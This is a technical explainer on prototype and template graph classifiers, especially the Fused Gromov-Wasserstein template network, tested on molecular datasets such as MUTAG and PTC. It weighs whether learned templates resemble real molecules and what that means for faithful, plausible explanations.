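# Why learned prototype graphs in end-to-end classifiers need not look like real data, and what that means for interpretability

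## Prototype classifiers and the explanations they promise

A prototype classifier is a machine-learning model that labels an input by comparing it with a small set of stored objects, called prototypes. A model that reads handwritten digits might store fifteen digit images and label a new image "3" because it is closest to a stored 3. Researchers have built such models for images, text, sound, time series and graphs, so a prototype may be a vector of numbers, a piece of an image or a whole graph. Interpretability researchers, who try to make models' workings intelligible to humans, like these models because the comparison also serves as an explanation: the input got its label because it resembles a particular prototype.

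In one family of graph classifiers, the prototypes are graphs learned together with the rest of the model, and they can look unlike anything in the data. Yet explaining a classification by comparison with a prototype seems to require the prototype to be a real case.

### A molecule as a graph

Drug developers want to know early whether a compound causes mutations. MUTAG, a small dataset for testing graph classifiers, contains 188 nitroaromatic compounds. The task, as *CIN++* (2023) describes it, is to predict whether each compound causes mutations in the bacterium *Salmonella typhimurium*. A companion dataset, PTC, concerns cancer in rodents. *Graph Kernel Neural Networks* (2021) uses its male rat results, which cover 344 compounds.

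A nitroaromatic compound has a flat ring, mostly of carbon, with a nitro group (one nitrogen atom bonded to two oxygens) attached. *Chemistry-intuitive explanation of graph neural networks for molecular property prediction* lists the nitro group among the known toxicophores, substructures that tend to make a molecule toxic, and reports that it pushed a graph network's prediction towards "mutagenic". Yet nitrobenzene, the simplest nitroaromatic compound, is not mutagenic, and in *Bacterial mutagenicity test data* five of nine nitrobenzenes tested were not mutagenic either. Since every molecule in the MUTAG dataset has a nitro group, a classifier must also use some other feature to tell them apart.

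A classifier receives nitrobenzene as a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges. *Graph Data Modeling* (Barraza-Chavez, Barghout et al., 2025) explains the usual convention to chemists. Each non-hydrogen atom is a node, and each covalent bond between these atoms is an edge. Nitrobenzene therefore has nine nodes (six carbons, a nitrogen and two oxygens) and nine edges. Each node is described by numbers called features. With three kinds of atom, a carbon is [1, 0, 0], a nitrogen [0, 1, 0] and an oxygen [0, 0, 1], so the molecule's features form a table of nine rows and three columns. A second table, the adjacency matrix, has nine rows and nine columns, with a 1 wherever a bond joins two atoms and a 0 everywhere else.

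For a real molecule, these tables contain only zeros and ones, in patterns that chemistry allows. The arithmetic also works with fractions, such as 0.4 of a bond or an atom that is half carbon and half oxygen. A graph that a computer adjusts number by number can therefore stop representing a molecule.

### From graph to prediction

A graph neural network turns the two tables into a prediction. It works in rounds of "message passing", in which every node replaces its feature vector with a combination of its neighbours' vectors. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *ProtGNN*, give the rule for one common variety, the graph convolutional network:

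$$h_v^{k+1} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{u \in \mathcal{N}(v)} W^k h_u^k \tilde{A}_{uv}\Big)$$

Here $h_u^k$ is the vector of node $u$ after $k$ rounds, $W^k$ is a matrix of adjustable weights, $\tilde{A}$ is a rescaled adjacency matrix in which each node also counts as its own neighbour, and $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with zero. After one round, the nitrogen's vector in nitrobenzene reflects its two oxygens and the carbon it is bonded to. After two, that carbon's vector reflects the oxygens too. The network then pools the node vectors, for instance by adding them up, into a single vector for the whole molecule, called its embedding. A small final network maps the embedding to a probability for each label. *Benchmarking graph-based models for in-silico toxicity prediction in drug discovery* (Suárez-Barro, Vidal Aguiar and Lama Penín, 2026) describes this pipeline as the common framework of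 the toxicity models it reviewed.

An embedding is a point in a latent space, the space of a network's internal features rather than its raw inputs. If an embedding has 16 numbers, each molecule is a point in 16 dimensions, and the distance between two points depends on what the network has learned to extract. Molecules whose structures look quite different can therefore have nearby embeddings.

During training, the loss measures how wrong the model's predictions are. Classifiers mostly use cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label, averaged over the training examples. For a mutagenic compound, the loss is about 0.11 if the model gives "mutagenic" a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gives 0.1. An optimiser then changes every adjustable number in the model slightly, in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many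 thousands of times.

End-to-end training adjusts all parts of a model together to reduce one loss on the final prediction. Older image classifiers worked in stages. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes how a fixed procedure extracted features from the pictures, a separate step formed a vocabulary of typical patches, and the classifier was trained separately. In end-to-end training, the prototypes are also adjustable numbers, and training changes them in whatever way lowers the loss unless something else in the design constrains them.

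The convex hull helps describe how far prototypes have moved from the data. The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages, with weights that are never negative and add up to one. For dots on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A prototype outside the hull of the data differs from the data in a strong sense, because no weighted average of real examples reproduces it. A prototype inside the hull can still be unrealistic. For example, the average of the tables of two different nine-atom molecules lies inside the hull by definition, even though it contains half-bonds. Whether a prototype lies inside the hull can also depend on whether the hull is drawn in raw feature space or latent space.

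### The comparison and the explanation

*Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes an early neural prototype classifier for handwritten digits. A trained encoder compresses each image to a vector $z$ of 40 numbers. The model stores 15 prototypes $p_1, \dots, p_{15}$ in the same latent space and computes the squared distance $\|z - p_j\|^2$ to each. A readout, the final part of the model, multiplies every distance by a learned weight for each of the ten digits, adds up the results for each digit and converts the ten sums to probabilities. A decoder turns the prototypes into pictures that people can look at. For one test image of a 6, the three nearest prototypes all decode to 6s, and the model assigns the label 6 a probability of 99.99 percent. The model's accuracy on the test set was 99.22 percent, compared with 99.23 percent for an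 ordinary network of similar design.

ProtGNN, the model of Zhang and colleagues, carries the idea over to graphs. It embeds the input graph as a vector $h$ and scores its similarity to each prototype $p$ as

$$\log\frac{\|p-h\|^2+1}{\|p-h\|^2+\varepsilon}$$

with a small constant $\varepsilon$ such as 0.0001. A perfect match scores about 9.2, a squared distance of 1 scores 0.69, and a squared distance of 10 scores less than 0.1, so only close prototypes raise the score much. For a molecule from MUTAG the resulting explanation might read: mutagenic, because it resembles prototype 3, which belongs to the mutagenic class. Zhang and colleagues compare this with the way chemists identify potential drugs by the functional groups they already know.

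Most explanation methods are post-hoc, meaning that a second procedure examines a finished model and proposes a reason for its output, which may be wrong. Li and colleagues point out that it is easy to produce several convincing but contradictory post-hoc explanations of a single prediction. A prototype classifier instead compares the input with its prototypes as part of computing the prediction. Chen and colleagues could therefore write that the explanations from ProtoPNet, their image model, are "actually used during classification".

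That is a strong selling point, but the sentence about prototype 3 asserts more than that a comparison took place. It makes three claims:

1. Prototype 3 resembles real data, here real molecules.
2. The distance between the input and prototype 3 measures a similarity that people, here chemists, would recognise.
3. The prediction really depends on that distance.

Similar claims appear in the literature on image models. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) reports that people consider ProtoPNet interpretable because its decision layer is simple and linear, its decisions rest on the prototypes alone, and the prototypes reflect meaningful and representative parts of the data. The survey lists agreement with human judgements of similarity among the open problems, not among these reasons.

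The claims can fail separately. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) illustrates a failure of recognisable similarity with two objects that are both red and round. A person shown the pair may conclude that the colour mattered when the model had matched the shape, even though both objects are real and the prediction does depend on the distance.

The way class scores depend on distance also complicates the explanation. In the digit model, most prototypes have a large negative weight for the digit they depict, so a large distance from the stored 0 lowers the score for 0. An image of a 6 gets its label largely because it is far from the prototypes of the other digits, so "it looks like this 6" is true but incomplete. One of the fifteen prototypes decodes to a 2, but each unit of distance from it lowers the score for 7 by 4.82 and the score for 2 by only 2.69.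 Anyone who judged that prototype by its picture alone would misread its role. For the other fourteen, the most negative weight is for the digit in the picture.

### Where prototypes come from

Whether prototypes resemble real data depends mostly on how they are made. The oldest way is to select them from the data, so every prototype is a real example. Bien and Tibshirani (2011), in *Prototype Selection for Interpretable Classification*, pick a short list of training examples for each class and give a new input the class of its nearest prototype. Their method chose 7s with and without a serif from a collection of handwritten ZIP codes and avoided any that looked too much like a 1.

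Prototypes can also be learned freely. They start as more or less arbitrary numbers, and the optimiser adjusts them to reduce the loss. The graph classifier central to this topic learns whole graphs this way. *Template based Graph Neural Network with Optimal Transport Distances* (Vincent-Cuaz, Flamary and colleagues, 2022), which introduced it, states that the learned graphs "will not actually represent realistic graphs from the data". Poché and colleagues regard this as a general weakness. They argue that examples need to be realistic for humans to interpret them, and that generated prototypes make a classifier less interpretable.

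Projection combines the two approaches. The model learns its prototypes and then replaces each with the nearest real example, or part of one, from the training data. ProtGNN does this every few training epochs, using pieces of training molecules from the prototype's class. *ProtoSSL* (2026) still uses projection, replacing each learned prototype with the most similar training case with the same label.

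The boundaries are slightly blurred. The digit model of Li and colleagues never projects its prototypes onto training examples, but its loss has an extra term that pulls each prototype towards some training example, and most of the decoded prototypes look like handwritten digits. They note that "prototype" is an overloaded word. They use it for something very close or identical to a training example, while elsewhere it may be only a convex combination of several. A reader of an interpretability paper therefore cannot tell from the word alone whether the explanation rests on a real case.

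### Faithful and plausible explanations

Interpretability research distinguishes between the faithfulness and the plausibility of an explanation. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model actually computes. Plausibility is the degree to which it makes sense to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued for keeping the two apart in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still uses their definitions and adopts their view that faithfulness comes in degrees.

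An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and the reverse. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that reads well but has little to do with how the model reached the forecast. They consider this possibly the worst case, since the judge will act on the explanation. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) makes the more general point that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may deceive users about the model's rationale. Faithful but implausible explanations get less attention. An example would be a complete printout of a network's weights and arithmetic, which would be exact but useless to most people.

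Asking people whether an explanation seems right measures only its plausibility, because people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Testing faithfulness requires checking the model itself, for example by changing a part that the explanation names and seeing whether the prediction changes. Jacovi and Goldberg hold models that are supposedly interpretable by design to the same standard as post-hoc methods. In their view, "inherently interpretable" is a claim that someone has to verify, and this applies to prototype classifiers.

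Of the three claims, dependence on the distance concerns faithfulness. Realism mainly concerns plausibility, because a chemist can understand a molecule but may not understand a graph with fractional bonds. Recognisable similarity concerns both, because a person who misjudges what the distance measures finds the explanation sensible but draws a false conclusion about the model.

When prototypes are learned freely, an explanation can accurately describe the classifier's computation without referring to a real case. Suppose prototype 3 is a graph that no chemist could draw as a molecule. The classifier still computes every input's distance to it, and the prediction may still depend on that distance. "Mutagenic, because it resembles prototype 3" could then be accurate about the computation, even though no real molecule matches the prototype. This leaves open what a user can learn from such an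 explanation.

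## How a classifier measures a graph against learned templates

The graph classifier that Vincent-Cuaz and colleagues introduced in 2022 stores a small number of graphs, called templates, and computes a distance that measures how badly each input graph matches each template. It uses these distances where an ordinary graph neural network would use a pooled embedding, so an input can affect the prediction only through its distances to the templates.

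### Describing a graph

The classifier represents each graph by three objects, $(C, F, h)$. The matrix $C$ describes the graph's structure, and its entry $C_{ij}$ gives the relation between nodes $i$ and $j$. Vincent-Cuaz and colleagues tried both the adjacency matrix and the shortest-path matrix, which gives the number of edges on the shortest route between two nodes. In nitrobenzene, the entry for an oxygen and the ring carbon farthest from it is 0 in the adjacency matrix and 5 in the shortest-path matrix.

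The matrix $F$ holds the node features, with one row $f_i$ per node. The vector $h$ gives each node a nonnegative weight, and the weights add up to one. They are all equal unless there is a reason to favour particular nodes, so each atom of nitrobenzene has a weight of 1/9.

A template has the same three parts, $(\bar C, \bar F, \bar h)$, but its numbers are adjustable. Its number of nodes is a design choice. Vincent-Cuaz and colleagues gave every template the dataset's median, which is 13 for PTC.

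### The distance between two graphs

Two graphs are hard to compare because their nodes come in no particular order and one graph may have more nodes than the other. Comparing them therefore requires matching their nodes. A coupling $T$ is a soft matching, a table with one row per input node and one column per template node. The entry $T_{ik}$ is the weight that input node $i$ shares with template node $k$. Each row must add up to the weight of its input node, and each column to the weight of its template node. Since a node can divide its weight among several nodes in the other graph, a nine-atom molecule can match a template with thirteen nodes.

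The Fused Gromov-Wasserstein (FGW) distance is the cost of the cheapest coupling:

$$\mathrm{FGW}_\alpha=\min_{T}\sum_{i,j,k,l}\Big(\alpha\,(C_{ij}-\bar C_{kl})^2+(1-\alpha)\,\|f_i-\bar f_k\|^2\Big)\,T_{ik}\,T_{jl}$$

The first term compares structure. Suppose the coupling matches input nodes $i$ and $j$ with template nodes $k$ and $l$. If $i$ and $j$ share a bond but $k$ and $l$ do not, the squared difference is 1, and it enters the sum in proportion to the matching weights. The second term compares features, so matching a carbon with an oxygen adds to the distance even when their bonds agree. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms. According to PythonOT, the project behind the optimal-transport library POT, $\alpha=0$ counts only features and $\alpha=1$ counts only structure.

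Both terms use the same coupling, so the minimum is a compromise between pairing atoms of the same kind and preserving the bonds. A matching that does one may fail to do the other.

Renumbering a molecule's nodes does not change its distance to a template, because the coupling can be renumbered to match. With shortest-path matrices, the distance is zero only when the two graphs are identical apart from the numbering. The best coupling is hard to find because the problem is not convex. A search can stop at a coupling that is better than those near it but not the best overall. The solver that Vincent-Cuaz and colleagues used guarantees only such a local optimum, so the distance it returns can be larger than the true minimum.

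### An example with two nodes

Two nodes are enough to work the distance out by hand. Let the input graph have a single edge of length $d$, and let the template have a single edge with value $c$:

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}0&d\\d&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \bar C=\begin{pmatrix}0&c\\c&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Every node has weight 1/2, and $\alpha=1$, so features play no part.

Suppose the coupling matches node 1 with node 1 and node 2 with node 2. Then $T_{11}=T_{22}=1/2$ and the other two entries are zero. Only four terms of the sum survive. Two of them compare a zero on one diagonal with a zero on the other and cost nothing. The remaining two compare the input's edge with the template's edge, once in each direction, and each has weight $1/2\times1/2=1/4$. The total is

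$$\tfrac14(d-c)^2+\tfrac14(d-c)^2=\frac{(d-c)^2}{2}$$

Swapping the two nodes gives the same cost. Spreading the weight evenly, with 1/4 in each cell of $T$, costs $cd/2$ more. When $c$ and $d$ are positive, couplings between these extremes also cost more than a one-to-one matching, so the FGW distance is $(d-c)^2/2$. For example, a real bond ($d=1$) and a template edge of 0.4 are 0.18 apart, while a path of length 3 and a template value of 1 are 2 apart.

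The penalty grows with the square of the gap. In this form, FGW behaves like a squared distance and can violate the triangle inequality. For example, edges of length 0 and 2 are 2 apart, but each is only 0.5 from an edge of length 1, so the distances through that middle edge add up to only 1.

The distance compares node features in the same way. Let the input be a carbon bonded to an oxygen, let the template be a carbon and a nitrogen joined by an edge of 0.4, and set $\alpha=0.5$. With the three-number code for atoms, the squared difference between two different kinds of atom is 2. Matching carbon with carbon also matches oxygen with nitrogen, with weight 1/2, so the feature term is $0.5\times2=1$. The structure term is 0.18, which makes the FGW distance $0.5\times0.18+0.5\times1=0.59$. The opposite matching pairs unlike atoms twice and gives a distance of 1.09, so the solver should return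 the first matching.

### From distances to a label

A classifier with $K$ templates represents a graph as a list of $K$ distances, one to each template. With four templates, a molecule of any size becomes four numbers. The readout turns these numbers into a probability for each label. In their experiments, Vincent-Cuaz and colleagues used a small neural network as the readout, with two layers of 128 units each.

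This readout is harder to interpret than the one in Li and colleagues' digit classifier, where each prototype had one fixed weight per digit. In a network with several layers, the effect of moving closer to template 3 can depend on the distances to all the other templates. The architecture also doesn't assign templates to classes, so a large distance can count as evidence for a label just as easily as a small one.

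Most versions of the classifier also run a graph neural network on the node features before measuring any distance. The network changes $F$ but leaves $C$ and $h$ alone, so the template's features have to be vectors in the network's latent space. A template node then has no atom type, whereas without the network it would have numbers for carbon, nitrogen and oxygen that a chemist could try to read.

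### How training changes a template

Write $D_k(G_i)$ for the FGW distance between training graph $G_i$ and template $k$, $\psi_v$ for the readout and $y_i$ for the correct label. End-to-end training then minimises the average cross-entropy loss $\mathcal L$:

$$\min_{u,\,v,\,\{(\bar C_k,\bar F_k,\bar h_k)\},\,\alpha}\ \frac1I\sum_{i=1}^{I}\mathcal L\Big(y_i,\ \psi_v\big(D_1(G_i),\dots,D_K(G_i)\big)\Big)$$

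Here $u$ denotes the weights of the graph neural network, $v$ the weights of the readout, and $I$ the number of training graphs. Unlike the digit classifier's loss, this loss has no term that measures how closely a template resembles real graphs.

The templates start out as real graphs. Vincent-Cuaz and colleagues sampled them at random from the training data, taking the same number from each class, and then trained the model for 500 passes through the data.

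To improve a template, the optimiser needs to know how the distance changes when one of the template's numbers changes. This looks complicated, because a different template may have a different best coupling. A result called the envelope theorem removes the difficulty. At an optimum, a tiny shift in the coupling has no first-order effect on the cost, so the optimiser can hold the coupling fixed and differentiate the rest of the formula. For the template's edge values this gives

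$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{FGW}_\alpha}{\partial\bar C_{kl}}=2\alpha\,\bar h_k\bar h_l\,(\bar C_{kl}-m_{kl})$$

where $m_{kl}$ is the weighted average of the input's entries $C_{ij}$ over all the node pairs that the coupling matches with $k$ and $l$. In the two-node example, $m_{12}$ is simply $d$.

To reduce the loss, each update moves a template edge's value towards the matched average in the input graph if a smaller distance would make the correct label more probable, and directly away from it if a larger distance would. The solver then computes new couplings and the process repeats. Edges between nodes with large weights move fastest, and an edge stops moving once one of its nodes has zero weight.

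Training also sets $\alpha$. All templates share one $\alpha$, because Vincent-Cuaz and colleagues found that a separate value for each template led to overfitting, in which a model fits the training data too closely to generalise. On PTC and on IMDB-B, a set of social networks, the learned values were always strictly between 0 and 1, so the model used both structure and features. The exact value is a poor guide to which matters more, because doubling the scale of the node vectors quadruples the feature costs, and a different $\alpha$ can cancel that change.

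### The limits on a template

After each update, the training procedure of Vincent-Cuaz and colleagues moves some of the template's numbers back to the nearest permitted values. The limits differ between the parts of a template:

- Edge values must be symmetric. For adjacency matrices they must lie between 0 and 1, and for shortest-path matrices they only have to be non-negative.
- Node weights must be non-negative and add up to one. This step often sets weights to exactly zero, which removes nodes from the template.
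- The features $\bar F$ have no stated limits. They can take any real values.

Vincent-Cuaz and colleagues suggest reading an adjacency entry as the probability that two nodes are linked, so they consider adjacency templates easier to interpret than shortest-path templates. But the limits apply to each entry separately, so they do not restrict how many bonds a carbon may have, and a template with an edge of strength 1 between every pair of nodes would satisfy them. Shortest-path templates are even less constrained. Real path lengths are whole numbers, and the shortest path between two nodes is never longer than a route through a third, but a learned matrix need not follow either rule. If no graph neural network comes before the template, a node could even have a value of −3 for its carbon feature.

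The software that most newcomers would use, POT's template layer, constrains templates even less. *Source code for ot.gnn._layers*, by Mazelet and Flamary, treats both edge values and features as free parameters, so an edge value can be negative or larger than 1. Flamary also helped design the original network. The templates also start differently. The helper functions in *GNN layers utils*, by Mazelet and Flamary, set initial edge values to random numbers between 0 and 1 and draw initial features from a normal distribution, so a template in this version is not a real graph even at the start.

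| | Original network (2022) | POT layer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | sampled training graphs | random numbers |
| Adjacency entries | between 0 and 1 | unlimited |
| Template features | no stated limit | unlimited |
| Node weights | add up to 1, can reach 0 | add up to 1, always above 0 |
| $\alpha$ | between 0 and 1 | between 0 and 1 |

A useful template can also have far fewer nodes than the graphs being classified. *Graph classification with Tempate Based Fused Gromov Wasserstein*, a tutorial for the library by Mazelet and Flamary, separates two classes of ten-node graphs. Graphs in one class form a single dense cluster, while those in the other form two clusters with few links between them. The model has two templates of two nodes each and a linear readout, and by the end of training it classifies every training graph correctly. The task is easy, though, because the node features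 alone distinguish the classes.

### Why the templates are learned

Using real training graphs as fixed templates would avoid this. Vincent-Cuaz and colleagues started from a theory of learning with similarity functions, under which a classifier can be accurate using distances to sampled examples. But such a classifier often needs many examples, and each FGW distance requires a separate search for a coupling. They therefore tested whether a few learned templates could replace many sampled ones.

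One test set, 4-CYCLES, contains graphs made of rings, and the task is to detect whether any ring has exactly four nodes. The nodes have no features and all have the same number of neighbours, so message passing gives every node the same vector. A standard message-passing network, the graph isomorphism network (GIN), scored 0.50, no better than chance. The template classifier used $\alpha=1$ and one template per class. Its average accuracy over ten runs was 0.63 with fixed templates sampled from the training data and 0.99 with learned templates.

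The classifier reached perfect accuracy with no more than $K=4$ learned templates but still fell short with $K=20$ fixed ones. Graphs within a class of 4-CYCLES vary too much for a few samples to cover them.

Templates sampled from the data are enough on a second test set, SKIP-CIRCLES. It has ten classes of circular graphs with extra links that skip a fixed number of nodes. Every graph in a class is the same graph with its nodes renumbered, so a template sampled from a class is at distance zero from every graph in it. Fixed and learned templates both scored 1.00.

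Vincent-Cuaz and colleagues then reduced the number of fixed templates on SKIP-CIRCLES and found that three were enough to separate all ten classes, or two with shortest-path matrices. At least seven classes therefore had no template of their own, and the readout classified their graphs by their distances to templates from other classes. For those classes, the explanation "this graph belongs to class 8 because it resembles a template of class 8" would be false, even though every template was a real graph.

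Both test sets are synthetic. For real data, the closest comparison is with an older method that also uses FGW distances, but measures them between pairs of real graphs and feeds the results to a support vector machine, a standard classifier. With adjacency matrices, this method scored 82.6 percent on MUTAG and 55.3 percent on PTC. Learned templates without a graph neural network scored 94.2 and 64.9 percent. On ENZYMES, a set of 600 proteins in six classes, the two methods were nearly equal, at 72.2 and 72.1 percent. The final classifiers also differ, so the templates may not account for all of the gains. The similar scores on ENZYMES suggest that the benefit of learning templates depends on the data.

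### Accuracy on benchmarks

In its developers' 2022 comparison, the full model had the highest accuracy of all the methods on each of eight standard datasets. The comparison used cross-validation to select models and measured accuracy on test graphs held out from training. The number of templates was usually two to eight times the number of classes, or 4 to 16 for MUTAG.

Two of the rival methods help show where the accuracy comes from. GIN uses the same kind of message passing as the full template model but adds up the node vectors instead of measuring distances. OT-GNN compares the node vectors with learned sets of points, which act as prototypes without edges. The table gives test accuracy in percent. The template models use adjacency matrices, and OT-GNN uses two message-passing layers. The last column gives results for a later model, GRDL, which *Graph Classification via Reference Distribution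 Learning* (Wang and Fan, 2024) evaluated separately.

| Dataset | Templates with graph network | Templates on raw graphs | GIN | OT-GNN | GRDL (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 96.4 | 94.2 | 90.1 | 91.6 | 92.1 |
| PTC | 72.4 | 64.9 | 63.1 | 68.0 | 68.3 |
| PROTEINS | 82.9 | 78.8 | 76.2 | 76.6 | 82.6 |
| NCI1 | 88.1 | 82.1 | 82.2 | 82.9 | 80.4 |
| IMDB-B | 78.3 | 71.3 | 64.3 | 67.5 | 74.8 |
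| COLLAB | 84.3 | 80.9 | 79.3 | 80.7 | 79.8 |

The lead over the best rival ranged from 2.4 to 5.3 percentage points across the eight datasets. The standard deviation between repetitions was 3.3 points on MUTAG and 5.7 on PTC, so the lead on any one dataset is weak evidence, though leading on all eight is more convincing.

The difference between the two template columns matters more for interpretability. Templates on raw graphs have features that refer to atom types, so they are the only ones a chemist might be able to read. They performed about as well as GIN or better, but on PTC they were 7.5 points behind the version with a graph network. Learning the node weights also helped, raising accuracy on raw MUTAG graphs from 92.1 percent with equal weights to 94.2 percent.

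The distances are slow to compute. On an ordinary processor, the template model took 12.1 milliseconds to classify one PTC molecule, compared with 0.19 milliseconds for GIN. Wang and Fan designed GRDL partly to avoid this computation, and report that it trains about ten times faster than the template network. GRDL stores one prototype per class, a set of node vectors without edges, and gives each input the label of the most similar prototype.

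Wang and Fan timed the template network but left it out of their accuracy table, so comparing its accuracy with their results requires combining two separate evaluations. On the seven datasets the evaluations share, the template network's 2022 scores are higher than every result in the 2024 table, which also covers two graph transformers. Many scores for older methods, including OT-GNN, are identical in both tables, but those for GIN differ slightly, so the test conditions may not have been the same throughout.

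GRDL's prototypes are also learned end to end, but they seem to stay close to the data. Wang and Fan plotted the MUTAG graphs together with the prototypes, found that the graphs lay around the prototypes, and concluded that the prototypes can represent the node vectors of realistic graphs. The plot shows latent vectors rather than molecules, and it was made with t-SNE, which preserves neighbourhoods better than large distances. It is still a reason to doubt that end-to-end training alone makes prototypes unrealistic. GRDL labels an input by its most similar prototype, whereas the template network passes its distances to a readout that can combine them in any way.

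## What the learned templates look like

Wang and Fan found their prototypes among the graphs they classify. Vincent-Cuaz and colleagues saw the opposite in their templates, though they inspected them on only one dataset, PTC. Drawings of the templates beside real molecules are good evidence that the templates are unrealistic. The claim that they are also exaggerated, meaning that they lie beyond the data rather than between real molecules, depends mostly on a plot that is harder to trust.

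### Templates at the edge of the plot

PTC's molecules have between 2 and 64 nodes. Vincent-Cuaz and colleagues compared models with 4 or 8 templates, with either no graph network or a two-layer one before the templates. Each molecule's 4 or 8 distances to the templates are too many to plot directly, so they used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the points vary most, and plotted the points along the first few. They preferred PCA to t-SNE because PCA preserves the overall geometry.

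A template is itself a graph, so it also has a distance to every template and can appear in the same plot as the molecules. The templates were extreme points and seemed to lie on a plane, while the molecules extended away from it at right angles as their distances to the templates grew. Vincent-Cuaz and colleagues suggested that the templates "might encode" exaggerated features that maximise the margin, which is how far an example can move before its predicted label changes.

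That explanation is a conjecture, because they did not measure a margin or compare the templates with others trained for a different goal. In their supplement, they add that unrealistic templates were to be expected because the readout is non-linear, but they did not train a model with a linear readout to check.

They also reported that four templates separated the two classes, though only along a curved boundary, and that using a graph network and more templates made the separation linear. This is weak evidence that the templates would separate new molecules. Models of this kind classified only 65 to 72 percent of held-out PTC molecules correctly, so a clean separation probably reflects molecules used in training. The colours that mark the classes may also be unreliable, since the figure's caption in the May 2022 preprint contains the note "need to debug colors".

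### How much the coordinates explain

Every template is at distance zero from itself, so it has the lowest possible value on one of the plot's original axes, even if it is an ordinary molecule.

Two templates are enough to show how far this goes. Let $a$ be the FGW distance between them. Template 1 then has the coordinates $(0,a)$ and template 2 has $(a,0)$. A molecule has the coordinates $(x,y)$, its distances to the two templates. Unlike the FGW distance itself, its square root obeys the triangle inequality as long as the solver finds the true minimum, so

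$$|\sqrt{x}-\sqrt{y}|\ \le\ \sqrt{a}\ \le\ \sqrt{x}+\sqrt{y}$$

On axes of $\sqrt x$ and $\sqrt y$, these inequalities describe a strip that starts at the line segment between the two templates and extends endlessly at a right angle to it. The templates sit at the strip's two corners, and every graph must lie within the strip. For example, if $a=1$ and a molecule is at distance 4 from template 1, its distance to template 2 must be between 1 and 9.

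Two molecules picked at random from PTC would produce the same strip if used as templates. Vincent-Cuaz and colleagues did not take square roots for their axes, so the edges of the strip bend in their plots, but each template is still where the permitted region touches an axis.

Something similar happens with more templates. Four points in four dimensions always lie in a three-dimensional flat subspace. If the templates are all equally far apart, that subspace is perpendicular to the direction in which all four distances grow together. Molecules are likely to spread out in this direction, because an unusually large molecule tends to be far from every template. The coordinates alone could therefore produce both the extreme templates in the plot and the molecules stretching away from them.

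The distance between a template and the nearest dots would be more informative. If the template were a molecule from the dataset, one dot would lie exactly on top of it, and similar molecules would lie nearby. A wide gap would mean that nothing in PTC resembles the template. Vincent-Cuaz and colleagues do not report these distances.

The preprint does not include a control plot with templates sampled from PTC. This would be easy to make because training starts from sampled molecules, which could be plotted before the first update. The preprint tests sampled templates only for accuracy on synthetic graphs. If sampled templates looked just as extreme, the plot of learned templates would not be evidence of exaggeration. Dividing each template's distance to its nearest molecule by the typical distance between a molecule and its nearest neighbour would provide a numerical check. A ratio near 1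 would place the template among the data, and a ratio of 10 would place it far away.

### The range of distances

The supplement also plots the distribution of the molecules' distances to each template. The distributions for different classes peak at different distances, which lets the readout separate the classes. The range of distances is considerably wider with two graph-network layers than with none, and Vincent-Cuaz and colleagues connect this to the templates' extreme positions.

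Larger node vectors could be a simpler explanation for the wider range. A graph network can produce node vectors of any size, and larger vectors give larger distances even if the templates are no further from the data in relative terms. Comparing the two models would require dividing each model's distances by the typical distance between two molecules in the same space.

If a model has no graph network, its graphs use adjacency matrices, and each atom type has its own 0-or-1 feature, then the structure term between two molecules is at most 1 and the feature term at most 2, so their FGW distance cannot exceed 2. The same limit holds for a template whose nodes are blends of real atoms. A distance above 2 would therefore prove that a template's features lie outside the convex hull of the real ones, but a distance below 2 would not show whether they do.

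### The drawings

Drawings of the templates avoid the problem with the coordinates. For a model without a graph network, Vincent-Cuaz and colleagues drew the four templates next to some PTC molecules. Darker lines show stronger edges, larger circles show nodes with more weight, and the colours depend on the node features. They wrote that one can "clearly see" the templates are not realistic graphs.

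This is the best evidence that the templates are unrealistic, but it is a judgement by eye about one trained model. The drawings also differ from real molecules in several ways at once, with fractional edges, mixed atoms and unequal node weights. A template with ordinary atoms and bonds would still look odd if its weights were uneven.

It is also hard to tell an exaggerated template from a blended one in the drawings. The average of two molecules lies inside the convex hull of the data, but it too has grey edges and mixed colours. The templates' numerical values could show the difference, because a carbon feature of 1.8 or −0.5, for instance, cannot come from averaging real atoms, but the supplement shows the features only as colours.

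The more accurate models, which have two graph-network layers, are even harder to inspect because their template nodes have no atom types and so can't be drawn as molecules. For these models, the evidence is the PCA plot and the wider range of distances, and both have other possible explanations.

### Templates that have to rebuild the data

Vincent-Cuaz and colleagues contrast their templates with those of unsupervised graph dictionaries. A dictionary is a small set of learned graphs, called atoms (no relation to chemical atoms), from which a method tries to rebuild every graph in a dataset. It uses no class labels. Díaz Martín, Medri and Murphy (2025), in *Gromov-Wasserstein Barycenters*, describe a version that represents a graph $Y$ by the mixture of atoms $X_1,\dots,X_S$ closest to it:

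$$\min_{\lambda}\ \mathrm{GW}\Big(Y,\ \sum_{s=1}^{S}\lambda_s X_s\Big)$$

The weights $\lambda_s$ are non-negative and add up to one. GW is a distance that compares only the graphs' structure. Training adjusts the atoms to make this error small across the dataset.

Suppose every graph in a dataset is a single edge with a strength between 0.2 and 0.8. Atoms with strengths 0.2 and 0.8 can rebuild all of them exactly, but atoms of 0.4 and 0.6 cannot rebuild the weakest and strongest edges. Atoms of 0 and 1 would work as well as 0.2 and 0.8, so the atoms must enclose the data but don't have to be typical of it. Vincent-Cuaz and colleagues say that dictionary atoms tend either to belong to the data or to form an envelope around it.

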